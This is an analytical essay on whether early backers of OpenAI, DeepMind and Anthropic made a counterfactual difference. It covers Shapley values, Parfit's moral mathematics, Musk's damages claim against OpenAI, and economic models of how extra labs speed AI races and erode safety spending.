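Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI can't have decided whether the lab opened, because OpenAI was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in March 2017. Some critics of early AI funding partly blame OpenAI's rise on this grant-maker, which spends mainly Moskovitz's money and is now called Coefficient Giving. The grant was for $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. If OpenAI had received all of it by 2020, the grant would have made up about 23% of the lab's donations, not far behind Musk's share.

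Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. It did not present the money as filling a funding gap. It was often reluctant to provide too much of an organisation's budget, but was comfortable in this case because OpenAI had significant funding from others.

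Within months, OpenAI's largest donor had stopped his regular gifts, and the promised $10 million a year became one of the few sums OpenAI could count on. The grant looked like a useful addition in March but may have been paying for essentials by December. A funder can check who else is giving when it promises a grant, but the grant may matter much more or much less by the time the money arrives.

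The grant also fits the replacement argument badly because OpenAI had not set out to raise $30 million. It had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered general support instead and asked for a role in running the lab. If Open Philanthropy had said no, OpenAI might have looked elsewhere for a smaller safety grant rather than another $30 million.

The board seat gave Open Philanthropy a chance to influence what kind of organisation OpenAI became. Immediately after Musk left, Karnofsky was one of four directors, alongside Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and the board later approved the for-profit arm.

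Few other funders could have known OpenAI so well. Dario Amodei, then a researcher there, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These connections mattered again in 2021, when the Amodeis were starting Anthropic and Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest.

### Microsoft and the move to a for-profit arm

Nobody involved seems to have thought donations could keep OpenAI at the frontier, even if they could keep it open. Musk said in December 2018 that OpenAI had zero chance of mattering against DeepMind without drastic change, Quartz (2026) reports. He told its leaders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to OpenAI's published timeline.

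In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that could offer investors a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, over seven times what all the donors gave between 2016 and 2020. Microsoft's total investment reached $13 billion by 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The money depended on the new structure because, as Fortune (2025) explains, Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to give billions as charity.

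Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that a nonprofit could have raised enough money, noting that Stanford had raised $3 billion. But Stanford has many alumni who donate, and OpenAI had already asked donors for $100 million and received half.

OpenAI found few investors at first, even with shares to sell. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion after Musk had left. He told Fortune that this was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and that he wrote to his own investors to apologise for how foolhardy it looked (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘He wanted to be CEO’*). He said of OpenAI's search for money, "There was no other source." He may have meant that OpenAI had only Musk to rely on, or that only Khosla would step in.

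Altman gave similar credit to Hoffman, writing in a private exchange in 2022 that he "supported us in a moment where no one else would" (quoted in *Highlights musk v altman openai*, 2026). Both accounts may be right about different moments. Together they suggest that offers were scarce in these years, but that OpenAI usually found one in time.

Microsoft's decision depended in turn on research that earlier money had paid for. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Bill Gates doubted the investment until April 2019, when OpenAI researchers showed him an improved GPT-2 that could summarise documents and answer questions about them.

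Many individuals could have given OpenAI $38 million in 2015, but very few companies could have put $1 billion into an unprofitable lab in 2019. OpenAI's growth money may therefore have been harder to replace than its founding money. Without Microsoft, the lab would probably have survived, but as a much smaller research group that could not afford to train the largest models.

### DeepMind

In 2010, DeepMind's founders were looking for money when few investors took human-level AI seriously. Hassabis and Legg travelled to the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco about advanced AI, and met Thiel through it. Such a long trip to reach one investor suggests they had few alternatives at home, although they may have just picked the person most likely to agree.

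Tallinn's money probably came too late to determine whether DeepMind existed. He told Hsu that he had known Hassabis since about 2011, the year after DeepMind began.

Later offers, such as the $1 billion pledge from Hoffman that Mallaby's 2026 biography describes, are weak evidence about what funding Hassabis could have raised in 2010. By the time of the pledge, he was running one of the best-known AI labs in the world. In 2010 he had a record in neuroscience and video games but no AI results that would reassure an ordinary investor.

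The small sum makes it more likely that DeepMind would have found another backer eventually. Thousands of wealthy people could have afforded to invest a few million dollars, and the founders needed to persuade only one or two of them. Hassabis and Legg had met at University College London, so they might also have kept working together as academics while they searched. But a university group could not have hired nearly as many people, and a delay of a year or two would have been quite possible.

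### Anthropic

In an online exchange in 2025, Remmelt, a critic of the AI safety community's support for new labs, wrote that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI development in the name of safety and that friendly billionaires had paid for it. Tallinn replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thought that if he had not invested, venture capital firms would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, as they had funded several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff.

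Remmelt answered that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up if Tallinn and Moskovitz had not funded its first round. Tallinn said this was certainly wrong, because the founders could have set up the company just as easily and raised the same sum, perhaps at a better valuation. He accepted that being able to point to investors who cared about safety might have helped the founders recruit their first employees, but he wasn't sure. Remmelt then largely conceded, writing that venture firms were already interested enough for Anthropic to have raised money anyway, probably a few hundred million dollars.

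This concession is only limited support for Tallinn's conclusion. Remmelt had strong reasons to resist the conclusion, but he offered no new evidence for it and seems mainly to have accepted Tallinn's word. Tallinn was in a good position to know, because he had led the round. But he also had a personal reason to believe this, since it clears him of having sped up AI, and he did not name any firm that had made an offer.

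The comparison with other companies founded by former OpenAI staff is also less helpful than it looks, because some of the best known started much later. Anthropic raised its $124 million in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, well after ChatGPT's success had sent investors looking for AI companies.

OpenAI's experience doesn't fit Tallinn's general claim well. Altman and Brockman were prominent founders in 2018, with famous supporters and a successful research team, but they raised only half of what they wanted. However, they were asking for donations, while Anthropic was selling shares. Tallinn's claim is most believable for founders who offer investors a return and raise money when investors have begun to take AI seriously. Anthropic's founders met both conditions, though investors were much less eager in 2021 than they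 later became.

The founders would also have had little trouble staying together while they looked for another backer. Four of the seven had co-written a 2020 OpenAI paper on how language models improve when trained with more computing power and data. The founders had already decided to leave OpenAI as a group, and they could show investors their experience building GPT-3, then one of the world's most capable language models. A long delay is therefore unlikely, and it is even less likely that the whole project would have disappeared.

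At least one potential investor turned Anthropic down: Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, who partly didn't want to signal approval of its plans. Anthropic went ahead without him. This supports the replacement argument for a single investor, but losing one small shareholder is a much easier test than losing the lead investor in the first round.

Tallinn thought the founders had chosen investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a big part in their early strategy. If he was right, the first money gave them more freedom, and they may have accepted a lower valuation in return. If a venture firm had valued Anthropic at twice as much, the founders could have raised the same $124 million by selling about half as much of the company. Accepting the lower valuation would show that they cared a good deal about who their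 shareholders were.

A venture firm would probably also have wanted a seat on the board. Tallinn told Hsu that he refused one because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a charity he co-founded that campaigns on the risks of AI. With money from another source, Anthropic might therefore have been the same size but had investors with more say and stronger reasons to push for early profits.

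Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, bought about $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic roughly a year after the first round, when the company was already well established. People sometimes count him among the investors who got Anthropic started. Remmelt did so at first, but corrected himself after Tallinn objected.

FTX's investment was growth money, but it may have been hard to replace. It was four times the size of Anthropic's first round, and Anthropic still had no product on sale. A venture firm willing to lead a $124 million round might have refused to provide $500 million, especially before ChatGPT was released. Without FTX, Anthropic would still have existed, but it might have trained smaller models for a year or more.

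### How the three labs compare

The entries in this table are judgements from incomplete evidence. The delays in particular are rough guesses.

| | OpenAI, 2015 | DeepMind, 2010 | Anthropic, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else might have paid? | Altman and other donors, for a smaller lab | Probably few investors, though the sum was small | Venture firms, according to Tallinn |
| How long to replace the money? | Up to a year for a small lab, perhaps never for one backed by a $1 billion pledge | Perhaps a year or two | Probably weeks or months |
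| Would the founders have worked together elsewhere? | Unlikely | Possibly, at a university | Very likely |
| What else did the money buy? | A famous name and a promise to cover any shortfall | A chance to hire more people than a university group could | Investors who cared about safety and wanted less control |
| Was it decisive? | Probably not for a small lab, quite possibly for a frontier one | Possibly | Probably not |
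| Confidence | Moderate for the small lab, low for the frontier one | Low | Moderate |

The case that other investors would have replaced Anthropic's first money is strong, except that so much of the evidence comes from one source, Tallinn. Identifying one venture firm that had been ready to lead the first round would justify more confidence, while evidence that several firms had refused would reverse the conclusion.

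Altman could have found money for a few researchers at OpenAI, but nobody knows whether Sutskever and others would have joined a lab without Musk's backing. That is the main uncertainty about OpenAI, and better financial records would not resolve it. For DeepMind, a written offer from a second investor in 2010 would be enough to suggest that the first investment was replaceable.

Tallinn's account makes it likely that his investment changed little. But the evidence for his account would have to be much stronger to put the chance that the money was decisive below 1 in 1,300. At that chance, the two cheques in the worked example had the same effect per dollar.

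## If each early investor could be replaced, could the whole group?

Tallinn argued that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere if he had declined. Every other investor in its first round could have argued the same. Even if each investor was right, Anthropic might not have opened if all of them had declined.

### Three backers and a venture fund

Suppose a lab needs $80 million to open, and three investors, Ana, Ben and Carla, each invest $40 million. If Ana had refused, Ben and Carla would still have supplied $80 million and the lab would still have opened. Her investment therefore made no difference to whether the lab exists, although it gave the lab more to spend. The same is true of Ben and Carla. But if all three had refused, the lab would not have opened, so their combined investment did determine whether it exists.

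Ana's effect is exactly zero only if the other two are certain to pay. Suppose instead that each has a 90% chance of paying, independently of the others. Her cheque then decides whether the lab opens only if exactly one of them pays, which has an 18% chance of happening. An investor who later says that the others had covered the cost may be forgetting how uncertain that was when she decided.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides credit for something that several people achieved together. If the investors join one at a time, the one whose arrival makes the lab possible gets all the credit for that order. Each investor's Shapley value is their average credit across all possible orders. Three investors can join in six orders. The second to join always completes the $80 million, and each investor comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets one third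 of the credit.

If a venture fund were willing to pay the whole $80 million if the lab came up short, the lab would open even if Ana, Ben and Carla all refused. The group's counterfactual effect on the lab's existence would then fall to zero, just like each member's.

The Shapley value now depends on who counts as a participant. If the fund counts, the four participants can join in 24 orders. The fund makes the lab possible in the 12 where it joins first or second, so it gets half the credit without spending anything, and the three backers get one sixth each. If only the people who paid count, each backer gets one third of the credit, even though the lab would have opened if none of them had paid.

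The table compares these cases with one in which the lab needs $120 million, and so needs all three backers.

| | If one backer refuses | If all three refuse | Shapley value of each backer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two are enough | Lab opens | No lab | 1/3 |
| The lab needs all three | No lab | No lab | 1/3 |
| Any two are enough, and a fund is waiting | Lab opens | Lab opens | 1/6, or 1/3 if the fund doesn't count |

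Ana's Shapley value is one third both when her refusal would stop the lab and when it would change nothing, so she can't use it to decide whether to invest. It is better suited to sharing out a reward, because the shares always add up to the whole. Counterfactual effects don't have to add up this way. When the lab needs all three backers, any one of them would stop it by refusing, so each one's counterfactual effect is the entire lab.

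Replacing the group is also harder than replacing one member. Someone has to find $80 million and be willing to invest after three other investors have said no. If there is an 80% chance that the fund would do this, the three backers together still raise the chance that the lab exists by 20 percentage points, even if none of them raises it alone.

### Acts that do harm only together

The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1984) describes how people miscount the good and harm they do in groups. In one example, a hundred miners in a flooded mine will drown unless four people stand on a platform and raise a lift with their weight. Four are ready, and a fifth could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Dividing the hundred lives equally among five rescuers credits each with twenty, as does the Shapley value, so joining looks better than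 saving ten. But if the fifth person joins, the ten die and no more miners are saved. Parfit concluded that people should judge an act by its counterfactual effects, comparing what would happen if they did it with what would happen if they did something else.

That rule has a problem when two gunmen shoot the same person at the same moment and either bullet would have killed. Given what the other did, neither gunman left the victim any worse off, so under the rule neither seems to have done wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm by itself. He defined the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. This definition excludes bystanders such as Fred Astaire, Parfit's example, whose behaviour made no difference to whether the victim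 lived.

If Ana, Ben and Carla's lab does harm, then under this argument none of them can escape blame by pointing to the other two. But the argument doesn't settle exactly who belongs to the group, because any two of them could have stopped the lab. Parfit noticed the same gap in a version of the mine story where five people stand on the platform, and said his definition needed a further claim. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected more broadly that Parfit had assumed an easy way to get from a group's total effects to each member's responsibility.

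The venture fund matters more than either difficulty because it was ready to invest, so the lab would still have opened if all three backers had refused. By Parfit's definition, then, the backers did not do the harm together. The smallest group that could have prevented the harm is any two of them plus the fund, which never paid anything.

The main reply to Parfit's argument came from Parfit himself, in a rough draft four years later, *What We Together Do* (1988). He wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to what a group does together. He now separated what a person should have done in light of all the facts from what the person should have done given the evidence at the time. In light of all the facts, the gunmen together acted wrongly, although neither did so individually. Blame attaches only to individuals, and Parfit thought it depended on what they intended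 and had reason to expect.

This gives different answers depending on what the gunmen knew and whether they had agreed to shoot. If each fired without knowing about the other, each is to blame for attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because neither would have fired without the other's promise. If they made no agreement but each expected the other to shoot, each should still have held his fire if there was any chance that the other would too, since doing so could not make things worse and might have saved a life.

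In many funding rounds, a lead investor settles the terms and others then join. The others' decisions may depend on the lead's, so a lead who says they would have invested anyway may be wrong. Tallinn led Anthropic's first round. His money may have been easy to replace, and his example may have influenced other investors, but nobody has shown that any of them would have stayed away without him.

Refusing can also make things worse, unlike holding fire. If Ana thinks the lab is dangerous and refuses alone, it opens anyway with one fewer shareholder who shares her worry. The best result for her may be that everyone refuses, the next best that everyone invests, and the worst that she alone refuses. Parfit treated cases like this as coordination problems. Each investor can be doing the best she can, given what the others do, while they all end up with a result that none of them prefers. They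 may be able to avoid this by talking before they invest.

### Could safety-minded investors have refused together?

In the 2025 exchange, Tallinn described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He granted that this policy was correlated with those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, and said the criticism of his investing was fair under functional decision theory. Under that theory, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone whose decision comes from the same reasoning. If Ana, Ben and Carla reason identically, Ana is in effect choosing between three cheques and none, so her choice decides whether the lab exists. Tallinn later explained that he used the term casually, to mean thinking about policies for people like himself rather than about single acts.

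If he was right that venture capital would have funded Anthropic from the start, his concession matters less than it seems to, because venture capital could have replaced all three backers together. If he was wrong, the correlation matters, since the safety-minded investors might have been decisive as a group even though each was replaceable.

Tallinn had mentioned Wei Dai's refusal to invest in Anthropic as an example of the reasoning he had in mind, but Dai said it wasn't. Dai had turned down an invitation to join the first round, which he recalled as valuing the company at $1 billion, because he didn't want to add to the risk of an AI catastrophe. He thought Anthropic had invited people known for their concern about AI safety partly to gain their implicit endorsement. Investing might have signalled that starting another lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders would be careful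 enough. He also worried that owning part of Anthropic would bias how he thought and spoke about it.

Dai could not have expected much say in return. As he remembered it, a separate investment vehicle would have held the shares, and its manager would have controlled the votes.

He rejected the decision-theoretic reading for two reasons. He thought researchers understood these theories too poorly to apply them to real choices. He also saw almost no logical link between one person's decision and another's, because people differ so much in their ethics, risk tolerance and guesses about one another. The group whose choices were logically linked to his might include little more than copies of himself in other possible universes. Another participant added that the theory could link only the choices of people who believed in it, since everyone else would decide on other grounds.

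Dai's objection is persuasive against the idea that one investor's refusal somehow settles what the others do. But people can still influence one another in ordinary ways, by talking, signing up together or setting an example. His own reasons for refusing depended on this kind of influence, because an endorsement matters only if others respond to it. One reader told him that his money was trivial and hardly any other investor would notice his choice. Another replied that early investors make much more difference than later ones, and that most of Anthropic's first staff had joined because safety advocates seemed to approve of it.

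Remmelt thought individual refusals were not enough and that the AI safety community should have coordinated to avoid helping another company of this kind get started. He accepted that the community would have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost its influence over their work, along with a great deal of money. But a joint refusal would also have withheld endorsements and recruits, which a venture firm could not easily have supplied. Remmelt conceded that venture firms would probably have provided the money, but they may not have been able to replace the safety-minded investors' approval. The case for a coordinated refusal is therefore stronger when it rests on withholding approval than on withholding money.

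Organising the refusal would have been difficult when a single billionaire could pay for a whole round. Suppose ten people could each fund the lab alone, and each has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to refuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is 35%. Venture firms would have had to refuse as well. Fewer refusals are needed to stop a lab that depends on several backers.

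Refusing also means giving up whatever the investment would have earned. Parfit imagined someone who can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and who knows that somebody else will certainly save the life. The rescuer should then save the arm. By the same reasoning, an investor who is sure of being replaced should ask what else the money could do. Tallinn said that investing leaves him with more to give to AI safety later, and that his giving will matter most if AI advances quickly. But he agreed that shares he cannot sell are little use for this if AI advances very quickly. Dai said he didn't regret missing the gains, partly because he found it hard to identify recipients he could be confident would do more good than harm.

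### Musk's share of OpenAI in court

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his damages expert, the economist and venture capitalist C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50% to 75% of the value of OpenAI's nonprofit to Musk, an early backer. The nonprofit owns a little over a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit business. Wazzan calculated that Musk should therefore receive between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion, plus $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion for Microsoft's gains, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Dividing the first range by his percentages implies that he valued the nonprofit at about $131 billion to $146 billion.

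The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists the four factors behind his percentages:

- Musk's share of the money that OpenAI raised before he left in 2018
- the stake he would have held in a for-profit company that the founders discussed in 2017, according to a draft table of shareholdings
- his current stake in xAI, the AI company he founded later
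- his contributions other than money, such as helping to recruit researchers

Lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft attacked all of these in OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026). Their most damaging objection was that Wazzan gave no percentage to Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the staff, though he had written that he needed to compare Musk's contributions with those of others. In his deposition he said "the other guys" were in whatever was left over. He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma, then admitted he didn't know who Kingma was.

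He also could not say how much of the 50% to 75% came from Musk's money and how much from his other help. The 2017 table described a company that the founders never created, and was based on Musk investing $100 million in it. For xAI, Wazzan had listed Musk's stakes in five companies and used the largest.

Wazzan treated the donations OpenAI received before Musk left as "seed funding" that mattered more than later gifts. This is the distinction between founding money and growth money, but he cited no evidence for it. When the lawyers asked when OpenAI had become established, he said it was a continuum. He could have found some support in the start-up studies, since small early grants sometimes do more than large later ones. But he could not have used those studies to calculate a percentage for Musk, and he would still have had to consider who might have replaced the money.

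Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical of Wazzan's figures but admitted his testimony. The Information reports that at a hearing in March 2026 she said he was "pulling these numbers out of the air" and, when Musk's lawyer mentioned the 50% to 75%, added "or 2%". Her order held that OpenAI's complaint about hand-picked factors concerned how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether the court could hear it. She also rejected the objection about other contributors, citing passages in Wazzan's report that she read as making the comparison. PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge* reports that she had noted at the hearing that Musk would have no evidence of damages without Wazzan.

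The order also let Wazzan assume that Musk's contributions had caused the gains, because damages experts may leave it to other witnesses to prove causation. His figures therefore did not account for what would have happened to OpenAI without Musk.

The court did not rule on whether the figures were sound. Judge Gonzalez Rogers heard Wazzan's testimony without the jury, in a separate phase on remedies, while the jury considered whether OpenAI was liable. The Daily Journal reports that he had been testifying for an hour when the clerk announced a verdict. The jury's finding that Musk had sued too late was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

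A Shapley calculation could produce a figure like Wazzan's, though he did not do one. Suppose OpenAI could not have opened without Musk but needed only one of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk would then complete the team in every order except those in which he joined first, so his share would be 75%. If OpenAI had needed all four founders, his share would have been 25%. Musk is indispensable in both cases, and his share is lower in the second only because the other founders are harder to replace. An expert who has not assessed the other founders can't know which figure is closer.

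### Cause, credit and responsibility

Musk told the jury that OpenAI would not exist without him. If that is true, his counterfactual effect was all of OpenAI. If someone else would have supplied everything he brought, it was close to nothing. Wazzan's 50% to 75% is a claim about how much credit Musk deserves, so it would be wrong in either case as an estimate of his effect.

A person can cause something that would have happened without them. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, considers a woman who shoots a man minutes before poison would have killed him. She still causes his death. In the same sense, Musk's donations helped cause OpenAI to exist by paying for its early work. This is compatible with the replacement argument, which concludes only that the donations made little difference to whether OpenAI existed.

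Responsibility for what a lab goes on to do depends on other things, including what its backers knew, intended and could control. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a book chapter that rejects Parfit's 1984 view, holds that when a group of acts causes a harm and a single act makes no difference to it, intentions determine whether that act is right or wrong. Musk left OpenAI's board before OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, so he could have been decisive in creating the lab and still bear little responsibility for that change. His lawsuit depended on separating credit from responsibility, since he claimed most of the credit for the nonprofit's value while accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its purpose.

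Tallinn's case is nearly the opposite. His investment probably did not determine whether Anthropic existed, but he made it while worrying that a new competitor might speed up AI. On Parfit's later view, any blame would depend on what Tallinn had reason to expect in 2021. If he had good reason to expect venture firms to invest in his place, that would count in his favour even if they would have refused.

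## How would one more lab change its rivals' speed, in theory?

Founding a lab buys chips and people, as funding an existing lab does, but it also gives every other lab one more rival. The others may respond by working faster, spending less on safety, or cutting back because their chances of winning have fallen. Established labs have much larger budgets than a newcomer, so even a small response from them could matter more than anything the new lab builds in its first years.

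Economists have modelled races of this kind since the 1970s. The models reduce each company to a few numbers. They can show why a new rival might speed the others up or slow them down, but not how much real labs changed speed when a competitor appeared.

### Races for a patent

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled identical firms racing to make the same invention. Each firm pays a single sum at the start, which sets its chance of finishing in any given year, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. When another firm joins, each firm's chance of winning falls, so each spends less. The invention still arrives sooner on average, because the newcomer adds more effort than the others withdraw. For example, if two firms each succeed at a rate of 10% a year, the average wait is five years. If a third joins and all three drop to 8%, the average wait falls to about four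 years and two months.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result for each firm's spending. In their model, firms pay running costs until somebody wins, and each firm spends more when rivals join. A firm that wins today gives up its place in a race it might have won later, and that place is worth less when there are more rivals. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million. If a place in a two-firm race is worth $30 million, winning now gains the firm $70 million. In a five-firm race, the place might be worth only $10 million, so winning now gains $90 million and justifies more effort.

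AI labs have both kinds of cost. They pay salaries and rent chips month by month, and can increase this spending when a competitor appears. They also sign contracts for data centres years ahead, which is closer to Loury's single payment. Patent-race theory therefore doesn't settle whether an established lab would put in more or less effort after a new one opened. The first success comes sooner under both sets of assumptions, but this doesn't hold in every model. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* (1987), described a market in which the amount of research does not depend on the number of firms.

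Loury also concluded that each firm spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores that its own effort lowers its rivals' chances. The harm in his model is wasted money. The model doesn't account for damage from the invention itself, or for a hurried firm building a more dangerous version.

### When cutting corners wins the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added that possibility. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

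Unlike competitors who only want a prize, the teams may also mind a rival's success. Their "enmity", e, ranges from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut adds danger only if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals, so every team takes more risk as the field grows.

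More teams also mean more danger when everyone's capability is public. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because strong teams can then be careful and only weak ones cut corners. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five.

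This model covers how careful the winner is, but not when the AI arrives. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied a similar race between states and found that it is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. How much a small lead raises the chance of winning is also central to newer models of AI labs.

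### Dividing the same resources among more labs

Two models published in 2026 include both speed and the risk of catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

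The model treats the number of firms and the resources of each firm separately, much like the distinction between founding money and growth money. If the industry has a fixed pool of resources, spreading it over more firms raises total speed and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Suppose two labs have $45 billion each and spend half of it on speed, or $45 billion in total, with the rest going to safety. If the same $90 billion is split among three labs, and the extra competition leads each to put 60% into speed, total spending on speed rises to $54 billion. The winning lab's safety budget falls by almost half, from $22.5 billion to $12 billion. These figures are invented, but the changes go in the same direction as in the model.

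Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. Below a critical number, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, catastrophe is so likely that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a firm that drops out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

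When there are fewer firms than this critical number, more money can make the race safer, because each firm can spend more on safety without giving up speed, but when there are more firms, extra money makes the race more dangerous. A plausible explanation is that a firm with good prospects will use part of any new money to protect them, and that a firm in a crowded field already has bad prospects, so it has less to protect and is mainly concerned with not being beaten.

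*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different method from this model, valuing the option to invest now or later, but it also contains a range of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting to lose by it. Both models assume that being first is worth a great deal. Finding out which side of the critical number the real industry is on would require estimating that value and how bad the companies think a catastrophe would be for them.

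### How much delay will a racing lab accept?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of each additional lab. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. It spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

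Going slower can reduce the danger because a lab learns more from safety research before it reaches each new level of capability. A lab will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces hazard, a running total of risk, by enough. Gan calls the required reduction the lab's hurdle. Cutting hazard by 0.01 raises the chance of getting through safely by about 1% of its current level.

The hurdle for each of a group of equal labs is

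Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB)

where:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the discount rate, the amount by which a payoff loses value if it comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets it at about 0.075 a month, which means that a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- Π is the prize for winning commercial leadership.
- B is what every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. Gan assumes that Π is three times B.

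The formula follows from comparing what a lab loses by waiting a month with what it gains. Suppose there are three labs, B is $1 trillion and the prize Π is $3 trillion, though only the ratio matters. Each lab has a one-third chance of the prize and keeps B whether or not it wins, so it expects $2 trillion if nothing goes wrong. If it arrives a month later than its rivals, its chance of the prize drops by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. This costs it $50 billion, or 2.5% of the $2 trillion. Discounting takes another 0.25%, so the month costs the lab 2.75%.

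In return, the lab's own models become safer, but its rivals' models don't. Each of the three labs creates a third of the total hazard. If a month's delay by everyone would cut the hazard by 6%, a month's delay by one lab cuts it by only 2%, which isn't worth a loss of 2.75%. The lab will wait only if a delay by everyone would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%. Replacing three with N at every step gives the formula.

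If a single rule slowed all three labs equally, none would lose ground to the others. The only loss would come from discounting, so a month's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the hazard by just 0.25%. A lab that is racing the others needs a cut 33 times as large to justify the same delay.

Another lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab is responsible for a smaller share of the total hazard, and a head start could take the prize from one more rival. The prize also becomes a smaller share of the industry's total value, but this offsets only part of the increase. In Gan's calibration, a higher hurdle leads labs to put more of their computing power into research and finish sooner.

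| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, adding a third lab shortens the takeoff by almost ten months, and adding a fourth shortens it by another three and a half. A fifth has no further effect, because four labs already spend everything on research except the 5% reserved for safety. The whole change comes from how rivals respond to the extra lab, since each lab arrives on a date that depends only on its own computing power and choices. In Loury's race, by contrast, a new firm helps partly because it adds another chance of success.

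### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The row for three labs is mostly assumed. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan then assumed that labs racing at this speed would spend half of their computing power on research, and set κ to match. The model calculates the results for two and four labs, but they depend on this choice.

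These results depend especially on how much an early arrival is worth. Halving κ cuts the research share of three labs from 50% to 8%, while doubling it raises it to the 95% limit. It is unclear which case is closer to the truth. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned that being first with an AI system might bring no lasting advantage, because companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and from its mistakes in the market. If so, a new lab gives its rivals much less reason to hurry.

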